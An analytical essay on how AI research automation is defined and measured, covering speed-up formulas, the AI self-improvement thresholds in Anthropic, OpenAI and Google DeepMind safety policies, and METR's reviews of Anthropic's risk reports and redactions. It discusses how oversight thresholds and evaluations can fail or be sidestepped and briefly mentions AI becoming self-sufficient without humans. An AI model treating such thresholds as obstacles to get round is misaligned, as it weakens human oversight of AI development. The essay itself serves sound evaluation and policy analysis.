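No single metric on the list would show that people have stopped adding anything. The most direct test would be to give the same long projects to people alone, AI alone, and people with AI. If AI alone beat people alone, it would pass the replacement test. If people with AI did no better than AI alone, people would be adding nothing to those projects. The projects would have to last months, and the company would have a newer AI by the time they ended.

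Anthropic's chart is easier to update because it tracks tasks the company already does. Its most important boundary is the point where a person no longer has to supervise, as with the step from 4 to 5 on Epoch AI's scale. A company could have AI leading 90% of its tasks without reaching that point, if people still corrected every one.

A measure based on the share of tasks also depends on how the company counts tasks. Choosing the design of the next model might be one task out of a thousand but matter more than the other 999. Epoch AI suggests that companies use a common task list to classify their internal AI use and to ask researchers how much AI helps with each kind of work. Two companies' charts would then be easier to compare.

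### The last few per cent of tasks

Suppose a research project involves 100 days of work, and AI can do 95 of them instantly. The researcher still has five days' work to do, so the project goes 20 times faster. In general, when AI does its part instantly,

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the work left to people)

Cutting the share from 5% to 1% would raise the speed-up from 20 to 100. This makes the last few per cent look decisive, but the effect is much weaker if the AI takes some time:

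| Share of the work AI can do | AI works instantly | AI works 30 times faster than people |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 12 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 23 times |
| 100% | No limit | 30 times |

Checking the AI's work could lower these figures. If checking a piece of work takes a person 5% as long as doing it, the 95 automated days require almost five days of checking. The project then takes nearly ten days, and the speed-up is about 10.

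The formula also assumes that nothing can make up for the missing 5%. In July METR used a different formula, in which extra output of one kind partly compensates for a shortage of another. It multiplies the two kinds of output together, each raised to the power of its share of the work:

research output = (coding output)^β × (other output)^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time spent on coding. In the example, where AI does 95% of the work 100 times faster, this kind of formula gives a speed-up of 79 (100^0.95), while the stricter formula gives 17. The stricter formula is probably closer to the truth for AI research, because a company that runs more experiments to make up for choosing them badly will soon run out of chips.

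Cutting the human time a project needs by a factor of 20 doesn't mean AI improves 20 times faster, because experiments also need chips. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, guesses that making everyone work five times faster would double the pace of progress. He understands the AI Futures Project's model to require a speed-up of about eight times, and a statement by Anthropic implies something like 40. A 20-fold speed-up would therefore more than double the pace on the first two estimates and less than double it on the third.

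The last few per cent more directly affect the date of full automation. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* treated full automation as a further step after AI could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability. In a forecasting model, the length of such a step can depend on the shape of a curve whose upper end nobody has observed.

Thomas Kwa's model, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), uses an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% automation but never reaches it. The AI Futures Model uses a similar curve for coding, but its default ceiling is 105%, so it crosses 100% at a definite level of capability. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary, but it has a large effect. If the two curves had the same slope and midpoint, the AI Futures Model's would reach full automation of coding at the capability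 level where Kwa's still had about 5% of the work left, because 100 is about 95% of 105.

Automating that remaining 5% could take a long time. Near the top of Kwa's curve, effective compute must grow by the same factor for each tenfold cut in the work left to people. This factor ranges from about 30 to 16,000, depending on Kwa's assumptions. At the growth rate assumed in the model for early 2026, about 13-fold a year, each tenfold cut would take between 16 months and almost four years, though automation would shorten this by speeding up progress.

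Kwa's median date for 99% automation is 2032, about five years after the November forecast for the superhuman AI researcher. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because Kwa built the model in about 15 hours, chose conservative assumptions, and published it in February 2026, nine months before METR's report on Anthropic. The model also doesn't separately represent research taste, which drives the faster forecasts.

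An AI may pass the replacement test before it reaches 99% automation, since it could do the last few tasks badly and still outperform a human staff overall. Full automation in the strict sense comes later, if at all, but much of the acceleration doesn't require it. In most of Kwa's simulations, research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035, with people still doing a small share of the tasks.

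## Company safety thresholds based on the speed of AI progress

If research can speed up that much while people still do part of it, a company that waits for full automation before tightening its safeguards may wait too long. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety policy with thresholds, meaning levels at which the company commits to stronger precautions or a fuller account of the risks. Some thresholds for AI research are defined by a skill, such as doing an entry-level researcher's job, and others by a result, usually that AI is improving some number of times faster than it used to.

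A threshold based on the speed of progress avoids arguments about whether a system counts as a researcher. If AI lets a company make two years' progress in one, it hardly matters whether the AI came up with the ideas or just kept the training runs from failing. But pace can only be measured over months, so a company may not learn that it crossed the threshold until long afterward. It also has to choose an earlier period for comparison and decide how much of the change in pace to credit to AI.

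### The three companies' thresholds

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contained both kinds of threshold in March 2025. A model would reach AI R&D-4 if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic defined as two years of progress at the average 2018–2024 rate within a single year. Anthropic measured progress in effective compute, which it estimated had grown about 35-fold a year in that period. Two years of growth at that rate would be a roughly thousandfold increase (35 × 35).

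The version that took effect in July 2026 keeps a factor of two but changes almost everything else. According to Cotra's summary, the threshold is met only if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs.

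Replacing the average rate with the fastest sustained rate makes the test harder to meet. Suppose a company's models gained an average of 10 points a year on some index, with a fastest sustained rate of 14. Doubling the average would take 20 points a year, while doubling the fastest sustained rate would take 28. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz calls the new wording harder to parse but fine.

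OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. This is close to a labour uplift. A model is "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. To meet the rule about faster progress, OpenAI would have to keep up that pace for several months.

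The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set a threshold for models that have substantially accelerated AI progress or can do so, with twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. The September 2025 version covers only models that have already accelerated progress, and it omits the example. Without a number, the threshold is vaguer, since people could reasonably disagree about whether a 50% speed-up is substantial. A separate level applies to a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same total cost.

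| Threshold | Condition | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, AI R&D-4 (March 2025) | Does all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Skill |
| Anthropic, AI R&D-5 (March 2025) | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress in one year | Pace |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Twice the fastest sustained earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | Pace and its cause |
| OpenAI, High (April 2025) | As useful as an engineer assisting every researcher | Labour uplift |
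| OpenAI, Critical (April 2025) | A superhuman research scientist, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | Skill or pace |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 (September 2025) | AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | Pace |
| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 (September 2025) | Does all the work of any AI research team at a similar cost | Skill and cost |

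OpenAI could be well past the point at which Anthropic would declare a dramatic acceleration and still be far below the pace that defines its own Critical level. The safety changes OpenAI described in November 2026 were to its procedures for handling models, and included written safety arguments and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. They do not change the thresholds for its self-improvement levels.

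### METR's criticism of the February report

Anthropic also publishes Risk Reports that assess the dangers of its models. In February 2026 it argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. It focused on whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate research, and used AI research as an early proxy for fields such as weapons development.

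Opus 4.6 scored near the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so Anthropic could no longer use them to rule much out. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools.

In its May 2026 *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR pointed out that the lowest probability employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as below 50%. If all 16 had put the chance at 40%, they would have ticked the same box as people who put it at 1%, and Anthropic could have reported the same result.

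Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign that Anthropic pressed them hard, but worried that people would be more reluctant to suggest a high risk in a conversation than in a survey. One of the five never directly answered the question. In its original review, METR objected that Anthropic had counted this person as a "no" and expected the company to correct the report.

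The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Employees read at the start that their replies would help rule the next safety level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about capabilities "we don't expect to see". METR suggested neutral wording, more respondents, and an option for probabilities below 1%.

METR's most important objection was to the threshold itself. A model could fall short of full automation and still speed up research enormously, for example if AI did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only set the direction. Anthropic's July policy, whether or not METR's criticism influenced it, covers this case because its threshold is based on the pace of progress and does not require AI to do everything.

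METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. Opus 4.6 had been public for months, and nobody had credibly reported that it was automating a dangerous field. METR had also run its own tests of the model. But it said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's next Risk Report came out in August and covered models up to 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, because its best task-based tests were no longer informative. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production software.

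The report also revealed an unreleased model, called Model 2, that Anthropic meant to keep for internal use. On AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic did not bother to give an internal research model a broad set of other skills. If so, a general index could miss some of the progress that matters most for automating research.

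Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less confident private version of this statement. The central estimate in that version was just under two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

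METR read the private version and used its figures to work out the speed-up behind one of the company's leading indicators, which came to 1.97. In METR's view, "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". The public statement fairly summarized Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold and how uncertain the company was. Readers would need to know both to judge whether an early warning had been triggered.

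METR assessed these July models in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The two conclusions are compatible because an early-warning threshold is useful only if a company crosses it before the danger becomes high.

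### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR based that review on a much larger investigation, which ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The investigation took the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff over the eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models and had not asked to.

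METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free access to Claude, mostly to analyse data. During the project, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and midway through the project it dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

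The main public evidence comes from AECI. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) describes this as twice the speed of "a year ago", but the baseline is the average rate over the 19 months before October 2025.

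The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It leaves out the choice of models and the assumptions behind the index, which matter at least as much. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

Mowshowitz notes that including unreleased models also raised the estimate, to 1.9 from the 1.7 or so in an earlier Anthropic system card. With those models included, it is hard to argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a single large jump and that progress otherwise continued as before, which was a possible reading when only public models were counted.

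The estimated speed-up also depends heavily on the starting date. If an analyst starts the new trend just before a big jump, the jump dominates the few months of data that follow. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, gives a speed-up of 4.28 times when the new trend starts at Opus 4.6. It also raises the possibility that Mythos was just a much larger model than its predecessors, in which case some of the jump might be temporary. METR's figure is less vulnerable to the effect of a single jump because it covers a longer period after the break.

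METR found a speed-up of only 1.4 times when it included models from all developers. It suggested that the difference could arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. This lower figure is a serious reason to doubt the size of Anthropic's acceleration, though Anthropic could really have sped up more than its competitors.

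METR based its overall estimate of about two on AECI and other evidence, and the team was not unanimous. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, and METR was unsure how far the improvement extended to open-ended work, where success is harder to define and score.

### What Anthropic redacted

The evidence Anthropic removed included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other developers go faster. METR kept the right to say where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, and it listed what it could and could not discuss.

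Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who is responsible for its scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. Brinsa reports that McCandlish acknowledged the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive.

That defence is plausible, because a description of which step in training had become faster, and how, would be valuable to a competitor. But the AECI analysis is the part outsiders can examine, and it is consistent with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. METR's greater confidence in a figure near two rests partly on evidence that outsiders cannot check.

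The problem is worst for claims about the future. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, but several forecasters, including the AI Futures Project, shortened their timelines after the report, as Mowshowitz describes.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

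A doubled pace would not meet Anthropic's threshold if it came only from hiring or from buying chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably contributed a lot in late 2025, so its guess of 80% for AI's share applies only to the acceleration as of October 2026.

Taking the AECI figure of 1.9, the acceleration is the 0.9 above the old pace of 1. AI's share of that gives the pace that AI alone would have produced:

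1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, or about 1.7

Both inputs could easily be wrong. The table repeats the calculation with the figure for all developers and with the top of METR's confidence interval, and shows the result if AI's share is half as large.

| Overall pace | AI's share is 40% | AI's share is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| 2.8 (top of the interval) | 1.7 | 2.4 |

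One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to code, and that they now try many more ideas with AI's help. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI, so METR's 80% is its own judgement.

AI was not yet making highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described "signs of life". The acceleration at Anthropic so far has therefore come mainly from people working with AI. The February report's focus on full automation would have missed this kind of acceleration.

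### From pace to labour uplift

Because faster researchers still have to share the same chips, a pace of 1.7 requires a labour uplift well above 1.7. In a simple illustration, suppose that progress depends equally on labour and computing power:

pace = √(effective labour × computing power)

Doubling both inputs would double the pace, but doubling only labour would raise it by a factor of √2, or about 1.4. If computing power stays the same, raising the pace by a factor of 1.7 requires 1.7², or about 2.9, times as much effective labour. AI would have to help the company as much as making everyone work almost three times as fast.

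The same formula converts some of the published estimates of uplift into a pace:

| Labour uplift | Pace in this illustration |
|---|---|
| 1.7 (Greenblatt's private estimate) | 1.3 |
| 2.75 (one of METR's scenarios from July) | 1.7 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff poll in March) | 2.0 |
| 12 (informal Slack polls in October) | 3.5 |

In the Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treated the result as very loose evidence, partly because people voted with emoji. Under this formula, a true 12-times speed-up would mean a pace well above METR's estimate. Staff may have been thinking mainly of tasks that AI does quickly, such as coding, and not of waiting for results or deciding what to do next.

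Greenblatt's much lower figure fits METR's estimate no better, since it implies a pace of only 1.3. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had also expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Either AI was helping more than he thought, or its share of the acceleration is smaller than METR guessed.

The labour speed-up needed for a pace of 1.7 depends heavily on the assumption of an equal split between labour and computing power. Greenblatt guesses that a fivefold labour speed-up doubles the pace, which would mean that a pace of 1.7 needs a speed-up of about 3.4 times. In his reading of the AI Futures Model, doubling the pace takes an eightfold speed-up, which raises the figure to 4.9. The Anthropic statement that seemed to imply a 40-fold speed-up for doubling raises it to about 17. Even Anthropic's own polls did not reach 17, so the factor of 40 is hard to reconcile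 with METR's estimate of how much AI contributes.

The formula also shows how far apart the companies' thresholds are. If AI were the only cause of the speed-up and computing power stayed constant, doubling the pace of progress would require four times as much effective labour, and the fivefold pace in OpenAI's Critical level would require 25 times as much.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed the line

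In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence, thinks the company has already met it. Much of the disagreement is about which comparison to use.

Anthropic's August statement, as Benzinga describes it, compared the pace of the company's research with what it would be without AI. On METR's October figures, the pace without AI would be 1.18, which is 1 plus the 20% of the acceleration not due to AI. The whole pace, 1.9, is about 1.6 times that, well short of two. The July policy instead compares the whole pace with an earlier one and requires AI to be a plausible cause. On that reading, the relevant number is 1.9, or about two if METR's overall judgement is right, and AI's 80% share of the acceleration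 should be enough to meet the second condition.

However, METR's baseline may be too low for the policy. The threshold is defined relative to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, but METR used Anthropic's average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR said this may have been an unusually slow period for the company. If Anthropic had earlier sustained a rate 20% above that average, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.2).

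In Cotra's summary, however, Anthropic meets the condition on pace if it observes *or expects* a doubled rate, so an expectation alone is enough. A company that says it may imminently reach the threshold is close to saying that it expects to, although "may" is weaker than "expect". The summary also sets no time limit for the expectation. On balance, Cotra's reading is reasonable, and "plausibly crossed" describes the public evidence better than either a firm yes or Anthropic's "not yet" from August.

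Mowshowitz doubts that whether a model technically crosses a threshold will decide what Anthropic does. He expects a company to change or get around a threshold if its model crosses it without seeming dangerous, and to act on an obvious danger even if the model hasn't crossed it. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds as written, because they are agreed in advance to avoid rationalising under pressure to release a model.

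On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days.

Such delays could also affect whether Anthropic meets its own threshold in the future. If Anthropic held back long enough, its measured progress could fall below twice the earlier rate, even though its models could still accelerate research as much as before. Slowing down would not have this effect on a threshold based on whether a model can do an entry-level researcher's job, because the model would keep that skill.

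## How the definitions compare and which imply which

The milestones can't be ranked in a single order, because a company can drop below a speed threshold without its models losing any skill. The table compares them on seven points. It includes Anthropic's current safety threshold and OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It leaves out Google DeepMind's threshold, which refers to "substantially" faster progress without giving a number to compare.

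| Milestone | Tasks | Compared with | Human supervision | Speed and cost | Ability or actual use | Who judges | Declared met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Coding for AI research | The company's best engineer | People set priorities | 30 times the copies at 30 times the speed, on 5% of computing power | Ability | Nobody named | No |
| Automated coder | All of a company's coding | Its whole coding staff | No human coders | As fast as the staff, on up to 5% of computing power | Ability | Nobody named | No |
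| Automated research intern | Well-defined research tasks | An intern, in name only | People direct it | No figure | Ability | OpenAI | Yes, September 2026 |
| Automated AI researcher | Large research projects | A researcher, in name only | People supervise it | No figure | Ability | OpenAI | No |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research | The world's best researchers without AI | None | No figure in the latest wording | Ability | Nobody named | No |
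| Full automation | All AI research | The same AI with people helping | None needed | No figure | Ability | Nobody named | No |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Top human experts | None | Any 10% of US remote jobs, on half the country's AI computing power | Ability | Nobody named | No |
| Powerful AI | Most intellectual fields | Nobel Prize winners | Answers its questions, as for an employee | Millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Ability | Nobody named | No |
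| Anthropic's threshold | AI progress as a whole | Its own fastest sustained earlier pace | Any amount | Twice the pace | Actual use | Anthropic | No, but it "may imminently meet" it |
| OpenAI's Critical level | AI progress, or research science | Its own 2024 pace, or human scientists | Any amount, if judged by pace | Five times the pace for several months | Either | OpenAI | No |

The intern is the only milestone that a company has declared met. OpenAI also wrote in September that it was "making strong progress" toward the 2028 researcher, according to Engadget. Neither the definition of the intern nor that of the researcher includes a success rate.

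Anthropic's threshold is numerical, and METR has examined it using the company's internal data. But METR reports that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

### The replacement test and full automation

Several of the milestones depend on whether a company could manage without its human staff. Let V(H, A) be the company's research output with human staff H and AI A, for a fixed number of chips. Then V(H, 0) is the staff's output without AI, and V(0, A) is the AI's output without staff.

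Replacement test: V(0, A) > V(H, 0)

Full automation: V(H, A) ≈ V(0, A)

Full automation implies the replacement test as long as AI is never a hindrance, meaning that V(H, A) is at least V(H, 0). If people add nothing, then

V(0, A) ≈ V(H, A) ≥ V(H, 0)

so the AI alone does about as well as the people alone, or better. To be sure that it does better, the AI's help to the staff has to be larger than whatever gap "about equal" allows.

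Staff who spend their days repairing bad AI code might produce only 80% as much with the AI as without it. If the AI alone also produces that much, people add nothing to its work, but the company would be better off with only the people. This exception probably matters little in practice, since the company could stop using the AI.

The converse is false. Suppose that:

- V(H, 0) = 1
- V(0, A) = 1.5
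- V(H, A) = 4

The AI passes the replacement test comfortably, but firing the staff would cut output from 4 to 1.5, a loss of 62.5%. This could happen if the AI ran experiments much faster than the staff but was much worse at choosing them.

Removing the AI instead would cut output by 75%. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and AI make each other more productive. Ajeya Cotra gives farming as an example on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, and by 100% without people, because tractors can't run a farm by themselves.

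Cotra uses the loss from removing people to define three milestones, which she calls adequacy, parity and supremacy. Parity is the point at which removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people:

V(H, A) − V(H, 0) > V(H, A) − V(0, A)

Cancelling V(H, A) from both sides leaves V(0, A) > V(H, 0), so parity is equivalent to the replacement test. She had also defined full automation less strictly, as the point at which the leading company could fire its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%.

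| Milestone | Condition | With the numbers above |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | V(0, A) > 0 | Met |
| Parity | V(0, A) > V(H, 0) | Met, since 1.5 is more than 1 |
| Cotra's full automation | V(0, A) > 0.75 × V(H, A) | Not met, since it needs more than 3 |
| Strict full automation | V(0, A) ≈ V(H, A) | Not met, since it needs about 4 |
| Supremacy | V(0, A) > V(H, A) | Not met, since it needs more than 4 |

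Cotra describes her version of full automation as somewhat beyond parity. In this example it is far beyond parity, because the AI would have to double what it produces alone.

Her version could also arrive before parity. Suppose AI labour simply adds to human labour, and chips are so scarce that doubling the pace takes eight times the labour, which is how Greenblatt reads the AI Futures Model. Output is then the cube root of total labour. If the AI workforce is worth three quarters of the human one,

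- V(H, 0) = 1
- V(0, A) = ∛0.75 ≈ 0.91
- V(H, A) = ∛1.75 ≈ 1.21

Firing the staff would reduce output by just under 25%, which satisfies Cotra's definition, but people alone would still outperform AI alone. If output were instead the square root of total labour, the AI workforce would have to be worth about 1.3 times the staff to satisfy the definition, which is past parity. So which milestone comes first depends on how tightly chips limit research. If the tolerance were much smaller than 25%, Cotra's definition would be less likely to be met before parity.

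If V in the definition of supremacy means the best result a company could get from what it has, adding people can never reduce V, because the company could send them home. Cotra is thinking of people who take part and get in the way, as a human partner does when playing chess alongside a computer. She also counts the cost of keeping them. A forecaster using the term would need to say whether V accounts for this interference and cost.

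Speed thresholds depend instead on AI's effect on a company's pace, V(H, A) ÷ V(H, 0), which does not involve V(0, A). If Anthropic's pace had doubled by October and AI accounted for 80% of the gain, as METR estimated, the ratio was about 1.7 (2 ÷ 1.2). But METR's figures don't measure what the AI could have done alone. When Cotra wrote her post, she thought that agents left to do all AI research would probably get "catastrophically stuck" and that progress would stop within weeks. She was not certain, and pointed out that it would be hard to notice when AI first became adequate, because no company would hand its research to a system that could barely do it.

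### Three imagined systems

The differences are clearest for systems that are very good in one respect and poor in another.

The perfect coder writes any code the company needs, and it runs as many copies, as fast, as the definition of a superhuman coder requires. But it has no research taste, so it cannot tell a promising experiment from a pointless one.

The doubling tool raises a company's rate of progress to twice the highest rate it ever sustained without AI. It stops after every step until a person approves or redirects it, so V(0, A) is zero.

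The narrow researcher does AI research better than the best human team, and people add nothing to its work. But it knows less biology than a first-year student.

| Milestone | Perfect coder | Doubling tool | Narrow researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Yes | No | Only with enough copies and speed |
| Automated coder | Yes | No | Yes |
| Automated research intern | Probably | On a loose reading | Yes |
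| Automated AI researcher | No | No | Probably |
| Superhuman AI researcher | No | No | Yes |
| Full automation | No | No | Yes |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | No | No | Depends on its other skills |
| Powerful AI | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's threshold | Unclear | Yes | Probably |
| OpenAI's Critical level | Probably not | No | Yes |

The perfect coder's effect on pace depends on how much of research is coding. Kwa points out that if the other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. A researcher who spends seven weeks of a ten-week project coding could complete at most 3.3 times as many projects. If the pace grows with the square root of labour, this would multiply the pace by at most 1.8, just short of Anthropic's threshold. If three quarters of the work were coding, the maximum would be exactly 2.

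Kokotajlo and Lifland expected more in 2025, when they guessed that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress five times faster. If algorithms account for half of all AI progress, as Lifland and Jurkovic roughly assumed for 2024, and the other half continues as before, the overall pace would be three times as fast ((5 + 1) ÷ 2). That would pass Anthropic's threshold but not OpenAI's. However, Kokotajlo and Lifland also expected the first superhuman coder to have at least a typical researcher's taste, which the perfect coder lacks.

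The doubling tool passes very few of the tests, but it is the closest of these systems to what METR found at Anthropic, where most of the acceleration came from people working with AI. Whether it counts as an intern depends on how much help "under human direction" allows. It would not count as OpenAI's automated AI researcher, because a person who approves every step is doing much more than supervising a project.

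If the narrow researcher's only weakness were biology, it would not be powerful AI, because Amodei names biology among the fields that powerful AI must master. It could still pass the December 2025 test for top-expert-dominating AI, which requires an AI that can do 95% of remote jobs in the United States. The jobs it couldn't do might fit within the remaining 5%. The narrow researcher might also not be OpenAI's automated AI researcher, if OpenAI still wants a system that does research in other sciences too.

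### Which milestones can be put in order

Some of the milestones do imply others, though usually with a condition:

- A superhuman coder is also an automated coder, because it can do far more coding than the existing staff with the same share of computing power.
- A superhuman AI researcher passes the replacement test for any company's own staff, since no staff is better than the best in the world. In the December 2025 definition it is also an automated coder.
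- Full automation implies the replacement test for a company's own staff, provided that AI helps them by more than the tolerance in "about equal".
- OpenAI's automated AI researcher could presumably do an intern's tasks, if OpenAI requires the same success rate of both.
- Top-expert-dominating AI implies a superhuman AI researcher, unless AI research is one of the exceptions that "virtually all" allows, and provided the company can run enough copies.

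An AI could pass the 95% test and still be unable to do AI research, because AI researchers hold far fewer than 5% of remote jobs. This would be a strange pattern of abilities, and nobody seems to expect it.

Full automation does not quite imply a superhuman AI researcher. At a company with mediocre researchers, the staff might add nothing to an AI's work even though the AI is still worse than the best human team in the world. At a leading company, whose researchers are probably close to the world's best, the two milestones should arrive at nearly the same time.

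Amodei's "powerful AI" is hard to place exactly among these definitions. A "country of geniuses" in programming and mathematics should be able to do AI research, but his definition has no replacement test, and "most relevant fields" is a weaker requirement than "virtually all cognitive tasks". Powerful AI very probably implies an automated coder, but it may not imply top-expert-dominating AI.

The definitions of the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher no longer imply each other in either direction. The researcher's definition no longer includes the factors of 30, so an AI could meet it by matching the best human team without the numbers and speed that the coder's definition requires. An AI could also meet the coder's definition without meeting the researcher's, as the perfect coder shows. The intern and the automated coder don't imply each other either, because an intern may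 need help with code and an automated coder may be unable to interpret an experiment.

The speed thresholds cannot be placed on the same scale as the others. The doubling tool shows that a company can double its pace without coming close to replacing anyone. AI can also match the human workforce without doubling the pace. If it simply adds to that workforce, total labour doubles, but the pace rises by a factor of only 1.4 under the square-root rule or 1.26 under the cube-root rule. A superhuman AI researcher would be certain to double the pace a company would have without AI only if a staff of the world's best researchers would work at least twice as fast as the company's own. Even full automation does not guarantee a large speed-up, because if chips were the only limit, people alone, AI alone and both together could all produce about the same amount. That is unlikely in practice, since a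 company can run more copies of its AI and improve what they do.

OpenAI's threshold of five times the 2024 pace usually implies Anthropic's threshold of twice the fastest sustained earlier pace. If both are measured at the same company, a fivefold pace would fall short of Anthropic's doubling only if the 2024 pace was less than 40% of the fastest sustained earlier pace, since 5 × 0.4 = 2. Anthropic's policy also requires AI to be a plausible cause of the doubling. A superhuman research scientist would also meet OpenAI's Critical level, but that implies nothing definite about pace.

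Many forecasters expect a stronger order than the definitions imply. The AI Futures Project and Mowshowitz both expect a superhuman AI researcher to lead quickly to top-expert-dominating AI. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) gives separate forecasts for AI that matches the best human AI researchers and AI that matches the best experts in every field, and expects automated research to lead from the first to the second fairly soon. These are predictions about what companies will do and how well it will work. If a company paused after building the narrow AI researcher, or could not get the data it needed for biology, the gap could last for years.

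### Proposals for standard milestones

Cotra's milestones would make clear what a forecaster means by AI replacing people, but the forecast would still not be easy to check, because V(0, A) can be observed only if a company removes its people from the work. She applies the same three conditions to AI production (the chips, factories, power plants and everything else needed to make and run AI), for six milestones in total.

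Production also matters for "self-sufficient AI", which could keep growing its own population if every human died. In the discussion *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra considers it nearly imminent, while Timothy B. Lee, who writes *Understanding AI*, thinks it might never happen. They share a definition, so they disagree mostly about the world, including robots and the practical knowledge that people never write down.

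*A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* proposes a scale based on labour uplift. It runs from "3x AIs" and "10x AIs" to top-expert-dominating AI and then to "very generally superhuman AIs", a level that its author admits is much less precise. Uplift also has a definition in terms of V. If kH is the same staff working k times as fast, the uplift is the value of k for which

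V(kH, 0) = V(H, A)

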